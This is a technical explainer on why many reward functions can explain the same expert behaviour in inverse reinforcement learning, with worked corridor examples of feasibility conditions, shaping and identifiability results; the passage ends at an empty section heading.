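# Reward ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, and how margins and l1 penalties choose one reward

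## What does inverse reinforcement learning try to find?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its recorded behaviour. The solution is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in, with higher numbers for situations it prefers. IRL reverses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a designer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches, usually by trial and error, for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

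For some tasks the reward is obvious. In chess a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and programs trained on this reward through self-play now beat the best humans. Household tasks have no such scoring rule. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics, gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, where reinforcement learning offers no guidance on which reward to use. Writing a reward by hand is often slow. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) considers a car merging into heavy motorway traffic. A designer can easily reward it for matching the speed of the neighbouring car, but keeping a safe gap in front and behind requires more terms, and the designer has to tune each against the others. IRL instead tries to infer the reward from how competent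 drivers behave.

### Markov decision processes

Most work on IRL describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of somebody who makes one choice after another in a world that may respond partly by chance. An MDP consists of:

- a set of states, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
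- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much a reward one step later is worth compared with the same reward now;
- a reward function R, which gives a number R(s) for each state s.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Some authors attach rewards to pairs of states and actions, but *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) uses the simpler version throughout, with rewards attached only to states.

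A small MDP called the corridor shows how the parts fit together. It has three states in a row, numbered 1 to 3, and two actions, left and right, which move the agent one step. A step into the wall at either end leaves the agent where it is. Transitions are deterministic, and the discount factor is 0.5.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always go right" in the corridor. The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected total reward from starting in state s and following the policy, with each further step discounted by another factor of γ. Suppose that state 3 has a reward of 1 and the other two states have none. An agent that always goes right and starts in state 3 stays there, so V(3) = 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2. From state 2 it collects nothing at first and reaches state 3 one step later, so V(2) = 0.5 × 2 = 1. Similarly, V(1) = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

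The Q-function answers a slightly different question: what does the agent get if it takes some action a once, whatever the policy prescribes, and follows the policy afterwards? In symbols, Q(s, a) is R(s) plus γ times the expected value V(s′) of the next state. For the corridor with this reward, the numbers are:

| State | Q, going right | Q, going left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
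| 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

Going right comes out ahead in every row. This is the test for an optimal policy that goes back to the mathematician Richard Bellman in the 1950s. A policy π is optimal if and only if no single departure from it, in any state, would bring the agent more:

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and every action a.

Checking one-off departures is enough, even though an agent could depart from the policy many times. A policy that passes the test has a value function that solves Bellman's equation, in which the value of each state equals the reward there plus the discounted value of the best available next step. As Rawat and Rust explain, that equation has exactly one solution. If two different value functions both solved it, applying the equation to them would shrink the distance between them to at most γ times its size, yet it would also have to leave them both unchanged, which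 is impossible. So the policy's value function is the best one attainable.

### The inverse problem

In the forward direction, the environment and the reward together determine the optimal value of every state, and standard algorithms can compute it. In IRL, the learner knows the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the expert policy, which is the rule that the observed agent follows. It assumes that this policy is optimal for some reward function and looks for that function. In the corridor, the learner has to find R(1), R(2) and R(3) from seeing an expert who always goes right. The reward of 1 in state 3 is one answer, but there are many others, including a reward of zero everywhere.

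In practice the learner doesn't see the expert's complete policy, only trajectories, which are sequences of states and the actions the expert took in them. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) separates the statistical task of estimating the policy from the task of inferring a reward once the policy is known. If every state keeps recurring in the data, the share of times the expert chose each action there converges to the probability that the policy gives that action. The transition probabilities can be estimated the same way if every action also keeps recurring in each state. If the expert always goes right, the learner needs another source of information about where left leads. It still makes sense to start with the idealised problem, in which the policy is known, because any ambiguity that remains there will also remain with any amount of data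 about the policy.

Cao and colleagues trace inverse reinforcement learning to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of an optimal controller could recover the costs that the controller was minimising. Economists took up related questions in the 1970s, and from the 1980s John Rust and others developed methods for estimating people's preferences from sequences of choices. In machine learning, the usual starting point is Stuart Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They first describe the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, then give three methods for picking one. The first handles a finite set of states, with a separate reward for each. The second is meant for very large or infinite sets of states,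 and builds the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a state such as speed or distance to the next car. The third works from a finite number of trajectories. In all three cases, Ng and Russell identify the surplus of solutions, which they call degeneracy, as a key issue.

### Copying the expert and learning the reward

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) describes two reasons to find a reward function. One is apprenticeship learning, in which the learner uses the reward only to behave as well as the expert. The other is to know the reward itself, for instance to find out what somebody prefers or to use the reward in a different setting.

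*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's own unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never find that reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, then a policy's value is the same weighted sum of its discounted feature totals. Two policies with equal totals therefore have equal value whatever the weights are, so a learner that matches the expert's totals does not need to find the weights. In one application, researchers used IRL to infer an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres.

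The argument for learning the reward itself is transfer, which means using a reward learned in one environment to choose actions in another. Ng and Russell, in a passage that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) quotes, call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Suppose somebody swaps the two controls in the corridor, so that the action labelled "right" moves the agent left. A learner that has copied the policy will walk to state 1 and stay there, but one that knows state 3 is the valuable one can work out a new policy.

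Economists have long wanted to use estimated preferences to predict how people would behave under new policies. Denmark has taxed new cars very heavily for a long time, so past data give little indication of what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study that estimated Danish drivers' preferences under the existing tax and then computed how the car market would look under other rates. It found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. A forecast like this depends on having the right preferences, and preferences that merely reproduce people's choices under the old tax may not be enough. Cao and colleagues likewise distinguish a reward that is good enough to imitate agents in their current environment from one that predicts what they will do in a different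 one.

The two purposes also call for different tests. Arora and Doshi note that comparing the learned reward directly with the true one reveals little, because multiplying every reward by the same positive factor leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Counting the states where the learned and expert policies disagree can also mislead, since one wrong action in a crucial state may ruin the whole task. They prefer the inverse learning error, which compares the values the two policies achieve under the true reward. It is a sensible measure of how well the learner copies the expert, although only someone who already knows the true reward can compute it. It is much weaker evidence about transfer, because a learned reward can have an inverse learning error of zero in the environment where the learner watched the expert and still lead to the wrong actions in another.

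Both purposes matter to researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people actually want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) defines the alignment problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but the robot does not know at first what that reward is. Any system that has to infer what people want from what they do faces the ambiguity of IRL, because the same behavior fits many different goals. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) apply IRL to language models in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. They learn an explicit reward from expert demonstrations, using a small set of features of the model's responses. Training on that reward improved both models that had already learned to imitate demonstrations directly and models that had not.

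### Norms, penalties and linear programmes

When many reward functions can explain an expert's behaviour, an algorithm needs a rule for choosing one. Ng and Russell turned this choice into an optimisation problem that favours rewards that make the expert's actions clearly better than the alternatives, and penalises large rewards.

When there are finitely many states, a reward function is a list of numbers, or a vector, and a norm measures how large a vector is. For the vector (3, −4, 0), the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, 3 + 4 + 0 = 7. The l2 norm is the ordinary geometric length, the square root of 9 + 16 + 0, which is 5. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value, 4. If the last entry changes from 0 to 2, the l1 norm rises to 9, the l2 norm rises to about 5.4, and the l-infinity norm stays at 4. Ng and Russell limit the l-infinity norm to at most R_max,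 so that no single reward may exceed R_max in absolute value, and they penalize the l1 norm.

A penalty is a term subtracted from the objective, the quantity an optimisation problem maximises, to discourage something without forbidding it. Suppose option A scores 10 and has size 8, while option B scores 7 and has size 2. Without a penalty, A wins. Now subtract λ times the size, where λ is the penalty weight. A still leads by 8.4 to 6.6 at λ = 0.2, the two tie at λ = 0.5, and B leads by 5 to 2 at λ = 1. The penalty weight is the amount of score lost per unit of size, and somebody has to set it. A constraint, such as the reward bound, instead rules out some options and leaves the scores of the rest unchanged.

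A linear programme is an optimisation problem in which the objective is a weighted sum of the unknowns and every constraint is a linear equation or inequality. For example, we might maximise x + 2y subject to x + y ≤ 4 and y ≤ 3, with neither x nor y negative. The permitted points form a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (1, 3) and (0, 3). The objective at these corners is 0, 4, 7 and 6, so the answer is x = 1 and y = 3. In a bounded region, some corner is always among the best points, and good solvers use this to solve problems with very many unknowns. Several points can tie for best. If the objective were x + y, every point on the edge between (4, 0) and (1, 3) would give the maximum of 4.

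IRL can be written as a linear programme because the value function of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend only on the environment and the policy. The Bellman condition for the expert policy to be optimal therefore becomes a set of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards. The l1 penalty contains absolute values, but it can also be made linear. A solver can replace |x| with a new unknown u, require that u ≥ x and u ≥ −x, and subtract λu from the objective, which pushes u down until it equals |x|. The reward bound adds two linear inequalities per state. An l2 penalty involves squares and can't be rewritten exactly in linear form, so a problem that includes one is no longer a linear programme.

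## Why do many reward functions make the same policy optimal?

The expert policy is optimal exactly when the reward function satisfies a set of linear inequalities, one for each state and each alternative action. These inequalities follow from Bellman's optimality condition, and Ng and Russell wrote them out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The reward functions that satisfy all of them form the feasible set.

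### Ng and Russell's condition

Take n states with a reward attached to each, and rename the actions in every state so that the expert's action is always a1. Renaming has no effect on where the actions lead. The derivation uses four objects:

- R, a column of n numbers, holds the reward of each state.
- V, another column of n numbers, holds the value of each state when the agent follows the expert policy.
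- P_a, one for each action a, is a table with n rows and n columns. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that action a takes the agent from state i to state j, so every row adds up to 1. P_a1 describes how the expert moves.
- I, the identity matrix, has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a column by I leaves the column unchanged.

The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the expert goes next:

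V = R + γP_a1 V

Moving both V terms to the left gives (I − γP_a1)V = R, and therefore

V = (I − γP_a1)^(-1) R

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* that the inverse always exists when γ is below 1. It equals the infinite sum I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + .... The entry in row i and column j is the expected discounted number of visits the expert makes to state j after starting in state i. Row i therefore gives the weight of each state's reward in the value of state i.

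The next step is Bellman's test, Q(s, a1) ≥ Q(s, a). Written out, each side is R(s) plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture for a course on robot learning, shows why this simplifies. The agent collects R(s) whichever action it takes, and γ multiplies both sides, so neither affects the comparison:

P_a1 V ≥ P_a V for every rival action a

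The inequality has to hold in every row. Substituting the expression for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every rival action a

The condition is easiest to read from right to left. The inverse matrix turns rewards into long-run values. Multiplying these by P_a1 − P_a gives, in row i, the expected value of the next state after the expert's action in state i, minus the expected value after the rival action. Every step of the derivation is reversible, so the condition is necessary and sufficient. If all the inequalities are strict, the expert policy is the only optimal one, as Komanduru and Honorio note.

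Zhu and colleagues test their method on a grid of 16 by 16 cells with five actions, which gives 1,024 inequalities on 256 unknown rewards. Even this many inequalities can leave more than one possible reward function, because each one only cuts off one side of the set of candidates. It would take only 256 independent equations to fix the rewards, since each would remove a whole dimension from that set.

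### The condition in the corridor

In the corridor, the expert always goes right, so a1 is "right" and the only other action is "left". Going right leads from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 3, so the rows of P_right are (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1). Going left leads from 1 to 1, from 2 to 1, and from 3 to 2, so the rows of P_left are (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0).

With γ = 0.5, the values follow from the end of the corridor backwards:

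- V3 = R3 + V3/2, so V3 = 2R3
- V2 = R2 + V3/2 = R2 + R3
- V1 = R1 + V2/2 = R1 + R2/2 + R3/2

The coefficients (1, ½, ½), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 2) are the rows of the inverse matrix. The margin in each state is the value of the state to the right minus the value of the state to the left, where the wall counts as the agent's own state:

- m1 = V2 − V1 = −R1 + R2/2 + R3/2
- m2 = V3 − V1 = −R1 − R2/2 + 3R3/2
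- m3 = V3 − V2 = R3 − R2

The condition drops the factor γ, so these margins are twice the gaps between the Q-values for the same reward, but they have the same signs. The expert policy is optimal when none of the three margins is negative.

| Reward (R1, R2, R3) | m1 | m2 | m3 | Is always going right optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | yes, and nothing else is |
| (0, 0.5, 1) | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.5 | yes, and nothing else is |
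| (0.2, 0, 1) | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1 | yes, and nothing else is |
| (5, 5, 5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes, but so is everything else |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes, but so is everything else |
| (1, 0, 1) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | no |

The last reward fails because an agent in state 1 does better by staying there and collecting 1 at every step than by crossing state 2, where it would collect nothing.

The formulas also show that m2 = m1 + m3, so if going right is best in states 1 and 3, it is also best in state 2. The inequality for state 2 therefore adds no information, and two conditions remain. R3 must be at least as large as R2, and R1 must be no larger than the average of R2 and R3. A learner who has seen the expert's entire policy knows only these two conditions on the rewards.

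We can measure how little the policy reveals about the reward function by drawing the three rewards independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero. The margins m1 and m3 are then independent, because the products of their coefficients, 0, −½ and ½, add up to zero. Each margin is positive half the time, so always going right is optimal for one in four random reward functions. Knowing the complete policy therefore eliminates only three quarters of the candidates.

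The conditions also put no lower limit on R1. The rewards (−1, 0, 1) and (−1000, 0, 1) both make the expert policy optimal, although state 1 is mildly bad under the first and catastrophic under the second. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) raises this problem for robots that work close to people. A robot that infers rewards from demonstrations may learn that the demonstrator avoids an outcome without learning whether that outcome is merely undesirable or catastrophic.

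### The feasible set is a cone

The condition requires a fixed matrix times R to be at least zero. If R satisfies it, so does every positive multiple of R, because the margins stay non-negative. If R and R′ both satisfy it, so does R + R′, because their margins add. The rewards that satisfy the condition therefore form a convex cone, which is unbounded and has flat sides that all pass through the origin.

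A cone of this kind always contains zero, and this one also contains every constant reward, positive or negative. Each row of P_a1 and of P_a sums to 1, so each row of their difference sums to 0. A constant reward gives every state the same value, and multiplying equal values by the difference matrix gives zeros. Adding a constant to any feasible reward therefore gives another feasible reward with the same margins.

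In the corridor the whole cone can be written down. Every feasible reward has the form

c × (1, 1, 1) + (m3/2) × (1, 0, 2) + m1 × (−1, 0, 0)

where c is any number and m1 and m3 are at least zero. The reward (0, 0.5, 1), for instance, has c = 0.5, m3 = 0.5 and m1 = 0.75. The vectors (1, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, 0) are the edges of the cone, and on each edge the expert is indifferent somewhere. Under (1, 0, 2), an agent in state 1 gets a total of 2 whether it stays there for ever or walks to state 3. Under (−1, 0, 0), only state 1 matters, and an agent in state 3 loses nothing by stepping back to state 2.

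The linear programme in the previous section has the same geometry. The corner (1, 3) was best for x + 2y, but it is also best for x + 3y, 2x + 3y and any other objective in which the weight on x is not negative and the weight on y is at least as large. Knowing only that the solver chose (1, 3) is therefore not enough to recover the weights. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes the set of feasible rewards in these terms. It represents a policy by its occupancy measure, which is the discounted share of time the policy spends on each state-action pair. The policy's value is proportional to the sum of the rewards weighted by these shares. The shares that different policies can achieve form a solid with flat faces, and a deterministic expert's policy is one of its corners. The feasible rewards are the directions in which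 no other point of the solid lies further out than the expert's corner, a set called the normal cone at that corner. A slight change in the reward's direction usually leaves the same corner furthest out, so the same policy remains optimal.

Occupancy measures depend on where the agent starts, so the set of feasible rewards does too. A corridor expert who starts in state 3 stays there and never visits the other two states. From that start alone, the reward (1, 0, 1) fits the behaviour, because staying in state 3 earns the largest available reward at every step. The state-by-state condition rejects this reward because going right would be a mistake in state 1. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines the feasible set as all the objectives that the expert may be optimising, and notes that earlier definitions are more restrictive because they assume the expert's policy is known in every state. Ng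 and Russell's condition makes this assumption, so a learner who sees the expert in only a few states faces even more ambiguity than the cone suggests.

### Degenerate rewards

Constant rewards, including zero, are degenerate because they make every policy optimal, not just the expert's, and so give no guidance on what to do. Parr's university lecture slides, *Learning From Observing Behavior* (2024), describe the problem as a linear program with constraints but no objective. This program has too few restrictions, and R = 0 solves it for any policy. Kim and colleagues add that whether a solver returns a degenerate reward depends on how it breaks ties.

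Excluding the zero reward does not help much. Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1. This removes the zero reward and fixes the scale, because only one positive multiple of a reward adds up to 1. But a reward that spreads the total evenly over all states and actions still meets these conditions, and it is as uninformative as zero. In the corridor, the equivalent reward is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

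Excluding constant rewards is also not enough. The reward (0.001, 0, 0.002) is not degenerate under the strict definition, since it makes some policies worse than others. But it lies on an edge of the cone, so an agent in state 1 is indifferent between staying and leaving. Adding (0, 0, 0.000001) would make the expert's choice strictly better, but by a margin too small to matter in practice. The feasible set therefore ranges continuously from rewards that clearly separate the expert's actions from the alternatives to rewards that barely separate them.

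### Rewards that depend on actions

Some tasks call for rewards on pairs of states and actions, for example when braking hard is unpleasant in itself. The immediate reward then no longer cancels, because the expert's action and the rival action may have different ones. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's theorem for this case:

[I − (I_A − γT)(I − γT_π)^(-1) E_π] R ≤ 0

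Here R lists the reward of every state-action pair, T holds the transition probabilities of all actions, and T_π holds those of the expert policy. E_π picks out the rewards of the actions the expert takes, and I_A is a stack of identity matrices, one per action. The inequality means that no action's Q-value exceeds the value of following the expert. Choi and Kim call the set of rewards that satisfy it the reward optimality region, and use it to save computation. Their algorithm changes the reward step by step and needs an optimal policy each time. If the new reward falls inside the region of a policy already found, the algorithm can reuse that policy instead of solving the decision problem again.

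The reward is more ambiguous here because the corridor now has six unknown rewards instead of three, but the same number of rival actions. Hanslope and Aitchison reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that the reward is the sum of a part that depends on the state and a part that depends on the action. With 100 states and 10 actions, the learner then has to find 110 numbers instead of 1,000.

The condition tests a candidate reward, but it doesn't produce one. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this an implicit description and contrast it with an explicit one, which generates all feasible rewards directly. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the explicit form for tasks with a fixed number of steps. With discounting, it reads

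R(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next state) − A(s, a)

where V can be any function of the state. A(s, a) is zero for the expert's action and can be any non-negative number for a rival. It is the amount by which the rival action falls short. The terms with V are a case of potential shaping, which never changes which policies are optimal.

Setting V to zero everywhere and A to 1 for going left gives a feasible reward for the corridor, which is −1 for going left and 0 for going right in every state. An expert with this reward dislikes going left and has no interest in state 3, yet behaves the same as an expert who wants to reach state 3.

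If the reward may depend only on the state, V determines the amounts A(s, a), and we must choose V so that none of them is negative. In the corridor, this requires V1 ≤ V2 ≤ V3. Choosing V = (0, 1, 2) gives R3 = 2 − 1 = 1, R2 = 1 − 1 = 0 and R1 = 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The reward (−0.5, 0, 1) passes the test, with margins of 1, 2 and 1.

Metelli and colleagues also observe that the set of rewards that make an expert's policy optimal depends on which actions the expert ever takes, not how often it takes them. An optimal agent takes an action with positive probability only if no other action is better, so any two actions it mixes must be exactly tied. Mixing can therefore rule out many rewards. Suppose the corridor expert goes right in states 1 and 3, but in state 2 goes left one time in a hundred. Then V1 must equal V3, and V2 must lie between them, so all three values are equal and only constant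 rewards remain. If the occasional step left was a slip, assuming perfect optimality has ruled out every useful reward because of a mistake.

### Three regimes

Komanduru and Honorio give a geometric way to tell whether an expert policy has any informative explanation, which depends on the policy and the environment. For each state i and rival action a, they treat row i of (P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) as a point F_ai with n coordinates. The corridor has three such points, (−1, ½, ½), (−1, −½, 1½) and (0, −1, 1), whose coordinates are the coefficients of the three margins.

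A reward R is an arrow from the origin in the same space. Consider the plane through the origin at right angles to this arrow. The margin for F_ai is positive if the point lies on the arrow's side of the plane, zero if it lies on the plane and negative if it lies behind it. Finding a feasible reward therefore means finding a plane through the origin with no points behind it. Whether such a plane exists depends on where the origin lies relative to the convex hull of the points, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In the corridor the hull is a triangle.

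A non-zero constant reward always makes the policy optimal, so the regime they describe, in which no non-zero reward does, can never literally occur. The coordinates of every point F_ai add up to zero, so all the points lie in one flat slice of the space, and the arrow of a constant reward is perpendicular to that slice. The three regimes make sense if the positions of the origin and the hull are compared within the slice, and if "no non-zero reward" is read as "no reward except constants".

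If the origin lies outside the hull, infinitely many rewards, not counting rescaled copies, make the expert's action strictly better than every other action in every state. This condition is called strict separability, and the corridor expert who always goes right satisfies it. The reward (0, 0, 1) has a positive dot product with all three points, and so does any reward close enough to it.

If the origin lies inside the hull, only constant rewards are feasible. Suppose the corridor expert goes right in state 1, left in state 2 and right in state 3. Optimality then requires V2 ≥ V1 ≥ V3 ≥ V2, so the three values must be equal and the reward must be constant. The three points sum to zero, which puts the origin at the centre of their triangle. The corridor has eight deterministic policies. Two of them, this one and its mirror image, lead to circular inequalities and are optimal only for constant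 rewards. The other six each correspond to one ranking of the three states by value, and each is strictly optimal for infinitely many rewards.

Real behaviour can fall into this regime even when it is rational. Zhu and colleagues describe an expert on a 48 by 48 grid who chases a single reward, which jumps to a random cell whenever the expert reaches it. The expert leaves the same cell in different directions at different times, and no fixed reward on cells explains all of these moves. They warn that the learner is likely to recover the zero reward in such cases. To avoid this, they split the recording each time the target moved and infer a separate reward for each piece, using only the states visited in it.

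In the remaining regime, the origin lies on the boundary of the hull. Some non-constant rewards are feasible, but under each one the expert's action ties with another action in some state. Consider three rooms, A, B and C, where an agent can stay or move. Moving leads from A to B, from B to A and from C to A, and the expert always moves. The choices in A and B require V_B ≥ V_A and V_A ≥ V_B, so the two rooms must have the same value. The choice in C only requires that C be no more valuable than A. The feasible rewards are those that give A and B equal rewards and C the same or a lower one. They can make C worse than the other rooms, but they all make staying in A or B as good as moving, so we can't use them to explain why the expert keeps moving between the two. The origin lies halfway between the points for A and B. This regime is also fragile, since a small error in the estimated transition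 probabilities can break the tie in either direction, and Komanduru and Honorio exclude it from their method.

They also assume that no point lies at the origin. A point lies there when a rival action has the same transition probabilities as the expert's action in some state. If the corridor had a third action, "wait", it would have the same effect in state 3 as going right, so the two actions would be tied under every reward on states. Strict separability would then fail, even though the expert's behaviour had not changed. The learner can avoid this by merging actions with identical transition probabilities in a state before it sets up the inequalities, which loses nothing as long as rewards depend only on states.

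## Which differences between reward functions matter?

Some differences between reward functions never matter. In the corridor, the rewards (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 2) rank all policies in the same order, so they lead to the same choices. Always going right is the only optimal policy under both (0.2, 0, 1) and (0, 0.5, 1), but these two rewards rank some worse policies differently. Under (0.2, 0, 1), an agent that starts in state 1 collects 0.4 by staying there forever and about 0.27 by pacing between states 1 and 2, so staying is better. Under (0, 0.5, 1), it collects nothing by staying and about 0.33 by pacing, so pacing is better.

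Whether reward ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. Either reward is enough to copy the expert, but to predict what the expert would do if state 3 were out of reach, you have to know which one is right.

### Scaling, shaping and redistribution

Positive scaling multiplies every reward, and therefore the value of every policy, by the same positive number. This leaves the ranking of policies unchanged in any environment and at any discount factor.

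Potential shaping is less obvious. It takes any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this never changes which policies are optimal. To see why, add up the discounted extra terms along a trajectory that visits s0, s1, s2 and so on:

(γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)) + γ(γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)) + γ²(γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)) + ...

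The term γΦ(s1) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s1) in the second, γ²Φ(s2) cancels with the third, and so on. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sn) − Φ(s0) is left. As n grows, γⁿ shrinks to zero and the total approaches −Φ(s0). The return of every trajectory from s0 changes by this same amount, so shaping can't change how policies rank.

In the corridor with reward (0, 0, 1), we can use the expert's values, 0.5, 1 and 2, as the potential. The shaped reward is then 0 for going right in every state, and −0.25, −0.75 and −0.5 for going left in states 1, 2 and 3, so shaping has replaced the reward for reaching state 3 with penalties for going left.

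If rewards can depend only on states, most shaping is impossible because the added term cannot vary with the action. In the corridor, this means Φ must be equal in all three states. Shaping with a constant potential c adds γc − c to every reward, so adding a constant k to every reward is the same as shaping with the potential −k/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.5, adding 1 to every reward corresponds to a potential of −2 and raises every value by 2.

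The equivalence fails when episodes can end, unless the potential is zero in terminal states, which the agent can't leave and where it earns nothing. Otherwise the leftover term γⁿΦ(sn) would depend on when the agent finished. Suppose an agent in a room can leave, which earns 1 and ends the episode, or wait, which earns 0, with γ = 0.5. Leaving is better. Now add 3 to every reward until the episode ends. Leaving at once earns 4, but waiting for ever earns 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + ... = 6, so the agent never leaves. Proper shaping would use a potential of −6 in the room and 0 at the exit. This would add 3 to each step of waiting and 6 to the step out, so leaving at once would earn 7 and waiting for ever would earn 6, the same difference as before.

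When the reward can depend on where a step leads, a further change is possible, called redistribution over successor states. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines it as any change that preserves the expected reward of each action in each state. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 for either outcome has the same expectation as a reward of 0 for one and 2 for the other. Redistribution can also change the rewards of impossible steps freely. Pressing "left" in the corridor never moves the agent right, so the reward for that event could be any number. If rewards depend only on states, or on states and actions, redistribution is impossible.

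Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. In the corridor, with rewards on states, the only such changes are scaling and adding a constant. No combination of these turns (0.2, 0, 1) into (0, 0.5, 1), so the two reward functions must rank some pair of policies differently.

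### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Skalse and colleagues describe both data sources and uses of a reward as ways of sorting reward functions into groups. A data source is a function that takes a reward and returns what a learner would observe, given unlimited data, if that reward were the true one. Two rewards are in the same group if they produce the same observations. The learner can at best identify the group that contains the true reward, and may end up with any member of it. For a use, such as computing an optimal policy, two rewards are in the same group if they give the same result. The ambiguity of the data is harmless for a use when every group for the data source lies entirely inside one group for the use.

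In the corridor, one data group contains all the rewards under which going right is strictly best in every state. Any of them is enough to find the best policy for the same corridor, but the group is too broad to determine how all policies rank. Ignoring scale and added constants, the possible rewards form a circle. The group covers a quarter of it, and each point on that quarter gives a different ranking.

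The groups also show which data sources are more informative. Anything that can be computed from the Q-function, such as an optimal policy, is at least as ambiguous as the Q-function. Skalse and colleagues find, more surprisingly, that a person's comparisons of short trajectories can be more informative if the person sometimes errs. If errors are more frequent when two trajectories are close in value, the error rate shows how much better one is, and unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible step. Comparisons without errors show only the order of the trajectories, which can be too little to find an optimal policy in a random environment, where the agent has to weigh gambles against each other.

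### What different experts reveal

An optimal expert's behavior shows which actions are best but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues assume that such an expert takes every optimal action with some positive probability, so the learner can treat any action it never sees as worse. They prove that the expert's policy then determines the reward up to what they call optimality-preserving transformations. These set each action's expected reward by the explicit formula for the feasible set, except that the shortfall A must now be strictly positive for every action that is not optimal. The formula depends on both the transition probabilities and the discount. Without the assumption about the expert, the zero reward would again be consistent with any policy.

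Many IRL methods assume that the expert makes mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value if the expert acted optimally afterwards. Mistakes become rarer as β increases. A maximum causal entropy expert instead maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. As motivation, Skalse and Abate describe a traveller who may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several changes, because a missed connection would outweigh the time saved.

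For both of these experts, Skalse and colleagues prove that the policy fixes the reward up to shaping and redistribution. The shaping that remains depends on the discount, and the redistribution depends on the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate work out what each kind of data is good for in the environment where the learner collected it:

| Expert | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same | Is the best policy settled? | Is the ranking of all policies settled? |
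|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal, takes every optimal action | any optimality-preserving transformation | yes | no, except with one state and two actions |
| Boltzmann-rational | shaping, redistribution | yes | yes |
| Maximum causal entropy | shaping, redistribution | yes | yes |

Mistakes are informative because a bad mistake is rarer than a mild one. If the corridor expert has the reward (0, 0, 1) and is Boltzmann-rational with β = 4, it goes right 73% of the time in state 1, 95% in state 2 and 88% in state 3. The log odds of going right are 1, 3 and 2, and dividing them by β gives the gaps between the Q-values, which are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.5. The margins are twice these gaps, and they determine the reward up to an added constant. A learner who knows β can therefore recover (0, 0, 1) plus some constant, whereas the perfect expert's choices narrowed the reward only to a quarter of the circle.

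These results assume that the policy is known in every state. Trajectories give less information. They reveal nothing about steps that the expert can never reach, and for states that an optimal expert avoids, they reveal only that the rewards are not high enough to make a visit worthwhile.

### When the environment changes

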